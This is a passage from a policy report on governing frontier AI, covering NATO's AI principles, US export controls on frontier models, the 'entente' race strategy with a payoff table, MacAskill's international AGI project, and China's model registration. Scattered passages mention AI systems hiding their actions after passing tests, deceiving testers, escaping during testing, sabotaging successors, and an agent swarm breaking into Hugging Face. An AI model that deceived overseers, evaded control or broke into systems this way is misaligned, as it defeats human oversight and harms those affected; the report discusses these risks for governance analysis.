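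Nearly all the forces NATO commands belong to its members, which can fight without it. For example, NATO played no active role in the American and Israeli war on Iran, as PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey* noted.

NATO deals with companies mainly as a customer. Its technical standards help its members' armed forces work together, and companies have to meet them to sell to those forces. NATO could therefore refuse to buy a model, but it could not inspect or fine the company that trained the model, or order that company to stop.

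### Principles for the allies' own AI

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, with six principles for the use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the principle closest to a rule on loss of control, requires that users be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

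That is a sensible rule for a drone. It would be harder to follow with a very capable system that behaved well in tests but later hid what it was doing, because the operators would have to notice the problem before they could switch the system off. The reliability principle has a similar weakness. Allies are to test AI within "explicit, well-defined use cases", but a general-purpose model may have dangerous abilities unrelated to its buyer's intended use.

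The allies made a political commitment to these principles, but the strategy sets no penalties and does not change their existing legal obligations. It applies to AI that NATO or its members develop or consider deploying, so it does not cover a company's own research until an ally considers using the result.

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 to account for generative AI. The new version mentions frontier models and calls the safety concerns about emerging AI significant, particularly in military use. The allies also wanted to monitor AI trends, write more standards and review procedures, and build up an alliance-wide testing system. But the threats they described in detail were human actions, such as disinformation campaigns and election interference. The published summary does not mention superintelligence or AI that escapes human control, and it proposes no limits on what developers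 may build.

The testing system is supposed to use centres linked to DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which supports start-ups whose technologies armed forces could use. Start-ups accept DIANA's conditions when they take its money, but it has no authority over anyone else. A centre that can test the software in a drone may lack the people to test whether a frontier model deceives its users. In its 2024 strategy, NATO acknowledged that it needed to find out where skilled testers and AI safety bodies were. Two of the best such bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI, belong to member governments, so NATO could ask them for help instead of building its own body.

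Twenty-three countries belong to both NATO and the EU, and their armed forces could end up with two sets of rules for military AI. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that the two organisations' systems for governing and testing it could diverge and leave the allies less ready for a crisis.

A wider gap has opened between Europe and the United States over military AI. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from a defence think tank in Tallinn, argues that competition with China has led the United States to drop many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that tells American national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions. European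 allies had assumed that AI weapons bought from the United States would follow the shared principles, but NATO has no court or inspector to enforce those principles if an American weapon does not comply.

NATO has given little thought to loss of control over AI. A 2019 policy brief from its staff college, announced in NATO Defense College's *New RD Publication* (2019), linked the idea of machines revolting to an apparently innate human fear and to stories such as *Frankenstein* and *Terminator*. Kunertova (2026) took military AI more seriously as a danger. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, she was concerned that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation, which could start or widen a war even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended.

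### AI in NATO's own headquarters

NATO has real control over the AI its own staff use. Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI FELIX, which sorts incoming documents and has cut the time this takes by 80%, and AIDA, which answers questions from classified files and cites the documents it used. Another project is meant to search military systems and public sources around the clock for early signs of a threat. Staff have also used language models to play both sides in war games. In 2025, NATO also bought a version of the Maven command system from the American company Palantir.

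A Data and AI Review Board oversees whether such systems follow the six principles. Its work is relevant to the risk of war through miscalculation, since commanders who trust a false warning from an AI system could make a crisis worse. It is much less relevant to superintelligence, because NATO does not train frontier models.

NATO now uses advanced AI models. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving the alliance's communications agency access to its advanced cybersecurity models. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that NATO operators had built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise in November.

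OpenAI said it was fully committed to NATO's principles. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, NATO has good reason to ask the company how reliably it can stop an agent. As a customer, NATO could make an answer a condition of the contract, which may be its most direct influence on a frontier developer.

But armed forces do not always use their buying power to make AI safer. Early in 2026, negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down because the company would not let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI instead, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. OpenAI set similar limits, but the dispute still showed other developers that refusing a military customer can hurt their business.

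### The Ankara summit and access to American models

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), they mentioned AI once, saying they were building a shared military cloud and "adopting powerful AI models". They did not mention testing or limiting those models. Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026) pointed out that the declaration has only six clauses, compared with nearly forty in 2024. The leaders therefore left out a great deal, but they did say that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon.

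Their practical decisions were about getting new technology sooner. NATO (2026) listed measures to speed up innovation and more than $40 billion over five years for defences against drones. NATO's (2026) summary of Rutte's closing remarks does not mention AI.

Frontier AI was a much bigger subject in private, because the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable had just shown that the United States could cut off its allies' access. Germany and other European countries had been asking for access to Mythos since April. The White House had also limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of approved American companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*.

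The government lifted the controls a week before the summit, which allowed Anthropic to proceed with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But the US Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Cybersecitalia's *Anthropic e l'AI al centro del vertice NATO* (2026) reported that a White House official said the administration was still working with allies on collective security.

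NATO had no say in either decision. Days before the summit, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) predicted that the official programme would barely mention the dispute. In June, G7 leaders had discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The plan was perhaps easier to discuss in the G7 because it has seven members and NATO has 32.

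The cut-off mattered militarily because allied networks are connected. If American defenders can use a model to find a flaw in shared software but their German colleagues cannot, an attacker may still get in through German systems. OpenAI's agreement with NATO in November has since reduced this problem for the alliance's own networks, but each member's access still depends on the US government and the companies.

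NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December to discuss Euro-Atlantic security, deterrence and defence, and support for Ukraine (NATO, 2026). Rutte did speak about AI at his press conference, where he said NATO was doing everything it could to have the tools and information it needed (Infostart, *NATO-ügyi közléssel érkezett Orbán Anita*, 2026).

### What NATO could contribute

NATO could give its members a shared assessment of foreign AI projects. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, and chip purchases and power lines give some idea of its size. A reliable assessment might even calm a race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own before learning that this "missile gap" did not exist.

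However, NATO collects little intelligence itself and relies on what its members choose to share. The United States has the most to share and can stop at any time. In October 2026 it suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warnings of ballistic missiles, according to Fix and Fiott's *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (2026). Months earlier, the incoming Dutch government had called for a European version of the Five Eyes, according to Chatham House's *What should a more European NATO look like?* (2026). Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) accepted that relying so heavily on American data-sharing systems was risky, but saw no workable alternative to a NATO-wide approach at the time. An American agency that learned something very sensitive about a Chinese laboratory might still not tell 31 other governments, for fear of a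 leak.

The alliance could also help protect model weights from theft. Its members already follow common rules for handling NATO secrets, including security checks on people and buildings, and they could apply similar rules to data centres that hold frontier models. The 2021 strategy called for security certification and audits of AI. The American government is more likely to act alone on sites in the United States. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*. NATO would be more useful for protecting American models that run in Europe or Canada. Better security would make it harder for a hostile state to steal a model and misuse it, but would do little if a company lost control of its own model.

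Common standards might have a wider effect. The allies could agree that their armed forces will not use an AI agent until independent experts have tested it, and will not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Each member chooses whether to adopt a NATO standard, so the United States could decline. If it adopted these standards, developers would have a strong commercial reason to meet them, since the Pentagon is the largest military customer in the world.

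Deterrence would work best against theft and sabotage. NATO could announce that an attack on a member's AI data centres would bring a joint response, as an attack on its power stations might. Threatening a country for getting close to superintelligence would be far more dangerous, because it could start the war the allies wanted to prevent. Threats of retaliation would not deter an AI system that had escaped human control.

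### The Nuclear Planning Group as a model

The European allies have depended on an American technology before. By the early 1960s the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, and the countries that hosted them had little say over their use. In 1962 the United States promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed. A plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries failed. In December 1966 the allies set up the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss nuclear policy and plans. Every member except France takes part.

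The group first gave the allies information and later some influence. In 1969 they agreed guidelines, largely drafted by Britain and West Germany, on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. Under NATO's current policy, a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit approval as well as authorisation from the American president or, for British weapons, the prime minister. The president keeps the final decision over American weapons and could use those based in the United States without asking anyone.

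An AI planning group could begin the same way. American and British officials would brief the other allies on the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Ministers would then agree on when their armed forces could use such models and what testing should be done beforehand. The allies would get earlier warning of new dangers, and the United States would hear objections before it acted. This would be a considerable improvement on June 2026, when allied governments lost access to Mythos and had no say in the decision.

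The comparison fails in several ways, starting with ownership. The US government owned its nuclear warheads and knew where each one was, whereas private companies own the frontier models and the government relies on their cooperation to examine a new one. If the companies withhold information from the government, the president cannot share it with allies.

Ministers can reasonably concentrate on the decision to use a warhead, because a warhead in storage does nothing until then. But an AI system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agent did in July, so an AI planning group would have to discuss training and internal use, which developers regard as commercial secrets. It would also have to plan for copying, since a thief who took a model's weights could run many copies while the owner kept the original.

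Finally, the allies have less to bargain with than they had in the 1960s. The United States wanted to keep West Germany from seeking its own nuclear weapons, and giving it a seat in the group helped. European AI models are far behind, so the United States has much less reason to fear that Germany would build a superintelligence if it were left out.

Even the nuclear arrangement now inspires less confidence. Fix and Fiott write that American disengagement could make the nuclear guarantee less credible, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Disintegrated deterrence* urges Britain and France to develop their nuclear forces into a European deterrent. If allies doubt a promise backed by sixty years of joint planning, they would probably doubt a new one about AI even more.

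### Could the other allies restrain the United States?

The United States can block any NATO decision that would limit its companies, and the other 31 members have little power to change its mind. The American economy is larger than all of theirs combined, as Rutte pointed out in December, and most of them rely on the United States for protection. They do have some things it wants, such as ASML in the Netherlands and the bases that several allies host for American forces. PBS reported that before the Ankara summit the Pentagon began a review of its forces in Europe, which considers, among other things, whether the United States has full access to those bases and to allied airspace. But an ally that refused access over AI policy might lose the troops that protect it.

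NATO would be more useful if the American government already wanted limits on advanced AI. That government could use the alliance to get the other 31 members to adopt limits too, which would leave developers with fewer countries to move to. Nothing in NATO's record suggests that it could persuade an American government that didn't want limits.

NATO's purpose is defence, and a military alliance may be the wrong body to judge whether a commercial model is safe. That purpose is only a small legal obstacle, because Article 4 covers any threat to a member's security, and NATO has taken on terrorism and cyberattacks without a new treaty. The political obstacle is larger. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* judged that a grand strategic agreement on AI between Europe and the United States was not feasible for now, partly because American policy was so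 unpredictable. The EU has since joined the American-led Pax Silica, but that agreement is about securing supply chains for AI. A bigger role for NATO could also put more frontier research under military secrecy, so the AI Office and the public would see less of it.

Consensus among NATO's members can be very slow. Sweden applied to join in May 2022 but became a member only in March 2024, because Turkey and Hungary held back their approval. NATO can also act fast. It first invoked Article 5 the day after the attacks of September 2001. Rutte argued in November 2026 that the alliance already had the command structures and plans to fight as one force, whereas governments with a separate European army might need two or three weeks to agree on who would do what. His remarks, reported in Yeni Şafak's *NATO chief Rutte warns of 'intensifying malign activities' against allies*, were about a Russian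 attack, for which NATO has prepared for decades. NATO has announced no such plan for an AI system out of control. The allies could write one now that sets out who may disconnect a network and whom an affected company must call.

China and Russia would not accept NATO as a neutral authority. In December 2025 Rutte called Chinese technology transfers to Russia a direct concern, according to Al Bawaba's *NATO chief warns of 'more dangerous decade'* (2025). If NATO organised frontier research, perhaps to secure a lead for democracies, China would probably respond by speeding up its own.

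However, NATO has helped to limit weapons on both sides before. In 1979 its members agreed both to station new American missiles in Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on removing such missiles. The talks eventually led to a 1987 treaty in which the two superpowers gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Five European allies that had hosted the American missiles, or prepared to, opened their bases to Soviet inspectors. If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI, allies with large data centres could admit inspectors in the same way.

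## Would a lead by democracies make superintelligence safer?

Some influential people in American AI think democracies should develop superintelligence first and then set the terms for everyone else. They expect a lead over China to give democracies bargaining power and time to make the technology safe. Such a plan would need Dutch chipmaking machines and a group of allies rather like NATO, but it would depend above all on the United States.

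### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to become militarily superior, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would become isolated and would eventually do better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology.

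Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which criticizes it. He says others privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in June 2024 in "The free world must prevail", part of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his argument that a country with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A coalition two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months to find out why a model was deceiving its testers and still be in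 the lead.

After that, Washington would negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. But a coalition that uses some of its lead time to work on safety will have a smaller lead to bargain with, and one that wants overwhelming military superiority will be reluctant to give up any of its lead.

### Amodei's position since his call to slow down

Amodei now wants to use some of the lead to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

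His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law hindered such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, limited to what they could verify.

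In a second essay, on 30 November, he proposed laws for the United States, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported.

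Much of the entente strategy therefore survives. In September Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips from China, stopping smuggling, and preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. His November essay backed three bills on chips, including the MATCH Act, which would put pressure on the Netherlands over ASML. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports those bills and agrees that the American lead is big enough for reasonable precautions. The biggest change since 2024 is to the instruction to scale quickly.

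Amodei sees no conflict between export controls and his worry about a race. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had become famous, that he was concerned about a race between equally matched countries. This is reasonable, because a company with a rival a week behind has almost no room for caution. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, says Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and could set a good example from second place.

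### How much time could a lead buy?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment. The US lead over China is shorter than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind, which is in the middle of other groups' estimates. If the United States stopped AI development for a year and China continued at its present speed, China would be ahead well before the year ended.

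If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, though by less, because they would have less to copy. They now learn from the outputs of American models and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

ChinaTalk also considers a limit on the computing power that American developers may use. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would lose proportionally less capability. China is short of chips, so it could not easily take advantage of the limit. ChinaTalk concludes that American regulators could slow development without an agreement with China and probably keep the lead, though it would shrink.

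A different policy would delay the release of new models without slowing their development. Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so the true gap might even widen. But this would not stop a model from escaping during testing or secretly sabotaging its successor, since the company would already be using it internally.

These estimates make Aschenbrenner's idea more plausible than the six-month figure alone does. The democracies would still have a few months to use, perhaps a year, if nobody steals the newest models. Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far they can slow down, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

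### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark thinks a lead by democracies is worthless if nobody can control what the winner builds. He calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "suicide race" because both sides lose everything if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it. If the West scaled up quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners.

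Tegmark proposes concentrating on "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Every country would adopt safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. A company that wanted to deploy AGI would have to show with numbers that it was safe enough. He compares this to the rules for nuclear reactors, whose operators must keep the risk of a meltdown below one in a million per year. Once the United States and China had their own standards, they would have a reason to align them and press other countries to follow.

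Nobody can yet calculate a one-in-a-million risk for an AI system, so Tegmark's standard would amount to an indefinite ban on AGI. Tools have also become harder to distinguish from AGI since he wrote, because companies now sell general-purpose models as agents that do many kinds of work with little supervision.

One reader replied that the dispute depends on whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader suspected that Amodei thought permanent dictatorship much more likely unless democracies acted. People who believe that could accept Tegmark's warning and still want to race. The reader also thought that alignment might be easier than Tegmark supposed, and that several of his examples of deceptive AI proved little. Another reader accepted that racing was disastrous but said the way to win was to reach an agreement, since one country's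 refusal to race would not stop the others.

Tegmark's objection is strongest against the 2024 version of the strategy, in which the lead came from going faster. It is weaker against a country that uses its lead to slow down, since that could give researchers time to solve the problem he describes. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely, but the company would be judging its own work at a time when it had the most to lose by stopping.

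### How fear of a rival encourages haste

An example with invented numbers can illustrate why two countries might race even if both understand the danger. Each country values winning at 100, a disaster at 0, and a victory by its rival at v. The value of v is low if the country expects the rival to conquer it and high if it expects to live well after losing.

If both countries are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. If either hurries, the risk rises to 30% for both. A country that hurries alone wins 90% of the time, provided there is no disaster. If both hurry, their chances of winning are even. The expected result for a country is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of the two possible victories, weighted by how likely each is. When both are careful and v is 0, that is 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0) = 47.5.

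| What the two countries do | Result for the first country if v = 0 | Result for the first country if v = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| Only the first country hurries | 63 | 68.6 |
| Only the rival hurries | 7 | 57.4 |
| Both hurry | 35 | 63 |

If each country places no value on the other's victory, hurrying is the better choice whatever the other does. It yields a payoff of 63 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival, and 35 instead of 7 against a hasty one. Both countries therefore hurry and get 35 each, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful.

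When v is 80, a country that trusts its rival to be careful does better to be careful too, getting 85.5 instead of 68.6. But if it is sure that its rival will hurry, it does better to hurry, getting 63 instead of 57.4. At this value of v, being careful is the better choice as long as the country sees at least a 25% chance that its rival will be careful. If v falls to 50, that chance must be about 75%. If v is below about 38, hurrying is better even when the country is certain that its rival will be careful.

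A government can therefore make its rival more careful by making its own victory less frightening. The entente strategy's promise of shared benefits, if credible, would raise the value Beijing puts on an American victory, but its plans for military superiority and for cutting off chips would lower it. The early signs are poor. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, interpreted Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to blunt China's progress and objected to a global safety framework without China in it.

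Beliefs about the danger also matter. If hurrying carried a 50% risk of disaster instead of 30%, a country that hurried alone with v at 0 would get 45, less than the 47.5 it would get if both were careful. Tegmark in effect believes the risk is far above 30%. If both governments agreed with him, they could be careful without liking each other at all, though each would still need to trust the other.

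A large lead removes the leader's reason to hurry, but not its rival's. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both were careful, and v is 0. The leader gets 85.5 by being careful and at most 70 by hurrying, even if hurrying made it certain to win. Its rival gets 9.5 by being careful, so it would gain from hurrying if that raised its chance of winning from 10% to just 14%. Export controls make the race safer only if they leave the rival so far behind that hurrying wouldn't help it, or if the leader offers it something better.

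### War and sabotage

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose it, the competition might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI, in which case neither country would win.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Governments cannot count AI capability as they can missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A country might also fear that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Some analysts doubt that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure, but the fear alone could make a government quicker to attack.

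A government might instead try to sabotage a rival that was close to superintelligence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs. If these failed, it could attack power supplies or data centres. Each state would know that the others could do this, so none would try to seize control of the world through AI.

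Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would carry out a preventive attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and a cyberattack might not stop a large project. It is also hard to imagine either of the two leading countries, which both have nuclear weapons, bombing the other's data centres over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is an obvious place for such a conflict to start.

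Heads of American companies now say publicly that AI has begun to improve itself, so the most dangerous condition is no longer hypothetical. Sabotage also depends on knowing what a rival is doing. With poor information, a government might attack a project that was far from superintelligence or miss one that was close. Either way, a coalition that tried to turn a small lead into a decisive one would face the greatest danger of attack just before it succeeded.

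Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States could get through this period without a preventive war and then make Beijing accept its safety regime, or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable harm. Rendall and colleagues think that could be very hard. They also doubt that Washington would prioritize safety once it had won, and point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator come to power in the United States.

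They suggest sharing solutions to alignment, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This precedent is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI system obey its developers better may also make it more useful to their country's military.

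### MacAskill's international project

The most developed design for a coalition is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. Several democracies would develop AGI and later superintelligence together, and agree to ban frontier training outside the project. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least briefly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

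The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries included for their place in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Any other country, including China, could become an ordinary member by buying shares. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely. France, the home of Mistral, would not be a founder either.

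Members would vote according to their shares. The United States would have 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries that kept the rules 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote. With its majority, the United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as the goals given to the AI or the release of its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

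The requirement for the founders' agreement is important, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. That is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so under the draft treaty the United States could make even those by itself.

Other safeguards are physical. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for them. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to reassemble them. An American president who seized the data centres in the United States would have chips but no usable model. These safeguards would fail if engineers had already made a complete copy of the weights, for example to run the model, so the project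 would need very strong security every day.

Countries outside the project would have to stay below a limit on training compute, initially 10^27 operations, a hundred times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. In return they would get cheap access to the project's models, part of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI. In terms of the race example, these offers are meant to raise v for countries that are not in charge. But they depend on the coalition keeping its promise, and it might soon be too powerful for anyone to force it to.

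MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, they began with temporary rules and negotiated permanent ones from 1969, which took effect in 1973. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but later lost its majority of votes. Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a valuable technology to get one system used everywhere. But the Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist safely, which may not be true of two superintelligence projects.

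The project might also speed up AI, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would attempt alone. MacAskill would gladly accept an earlier AGI if its developers had more power to stop and start. That would be a bad trade if the members later disagreed about when to stop.

He expects most of the plan's details to be wrong, no longer plans to pursue this line of research, and worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. He has also become less sure that the project is desirable, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only moderately fast and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. In that case, well-regulated companies might do better. The plan is still useful as a draft for a crisis, when governments might have only weeks to agree on one.

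### Is there still a coalition to lead?

Another objection is that the rift between the United States and Europe has removed the basis for any entente. The strategy relies on democracies trusting one another enough to pool their advantages, and on the strongest member sharing its gains. After the June export controls, Trump's tariff threats and the split over military AI, European governments have reason to ask whether they would be partners in the coalition or only buy from it.

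Supporters can reply that a coalition needs common interests more than affection. Washington lifted the June controls within weeks, and OpenAI has since given NATO access to its advanced cybersecurity models. The United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines, while Europe relies on American models. MacAskill does not assume much trust either. He proposes kill switches because the United States might betray its partners, and his ways to make it join include threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or close markets to American AI. A new president could also repair relations, though perhaps too late if superintelligence is only a few years away.

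A coalition is still possible despite the rift, but for now a "lead by democracies" means a lead by a few American companies, and only the American government can order them to use it for safety. Kumari reports that Trump has refused to slow down and argues that "whoever wins AI wins". The safety case for the entente requires a leader willing to give up some of its advantage, and the present American government says it is not.

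MacAskill suggests that the other democracies first form a group, because together they would have more bargaining power and could act as a stronger check on the United States. The EU's planned work with Canada and Britain on testing and verification is a small start. But the three have not publicly discussed what they would ask of Washington in return for the machines, chips and engineers it needs.

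## How does China control its own AI developers?

China's government has more direct authority over its AI developers than the EU or NATO has over any developer. So far it has used that authority mainly to control the text, images and videos that AI systems produce. Its guidance on catastrophic risk is newer and mostly voluntary.

China has no general AI law, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted in November. Officials rely on narrower rules, mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and is also an office of the Communist Party.

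### Registration before release

The CAC's oldest tool for regulating AI is a registry of algorithms. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could shape public opinion or mobilise people has had to register it within ten working days of launch. The company describes what the algorithm does and submits its own assessment of the risks. If a company refuses to register, the CAC can stop it from updating the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000.

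In August 2023, the CAC and six other agencies brought in stricter rules for chatbots and other generative services, called the Interim Measures for generative AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that providers able to influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before deployment. They must show that a model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

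The company does the assessment itself or hires another firm to do it, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the service and forward the application to Beijing. The CAC can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and can have foreign services blocked. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative services.

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally to design a successor without registering anything. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, but it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development.

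### What the security assessment tests

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works closely with the CAC and sets the details of the assessment. Its standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that incites people to overthrow the state. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden subjects. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it should answer, which stops companies from passing by blocking every question about politics.

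Those pass rates may be high enough for censorship, because moderators can delete the answers that slip through, but they would be far too low to prevent a catastrophe. A model that gave one in twenty would-be terrorists a working recipe for a nerve agent would be extremely dangerous. None of the 31 risks concerns whether a model can break into computers, deceive its testers or copy itself.

Enforcement has also mostly concerned content. In the first phase of a campaign in 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* describes the detention of a man in Jiangsu province who had used AI to invent a story about two officials being punished. A Shanghai court sentenced one person to four years in prison and another to 18 months for an app that produced obscene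 material, and both appealed.

These cases show that officials can find and punish people who misuse AI in public. They are weak evidence that the same officials could spot a dangerous model inside Alibaba or DeepSeek, where the signs would be technical and the public would not see them.

China could extend the registration system to cover dangerous capabilities fairly easily, at least in law. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reports that inspectors already collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls. New standards could add questions about hacking and autonomy, and require another review when a company retrains a model or connects it to new tools. The CAC would then have to judge the companies' answers, which takes different skills from checking a chatbot's political content.

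### Labels and national standards

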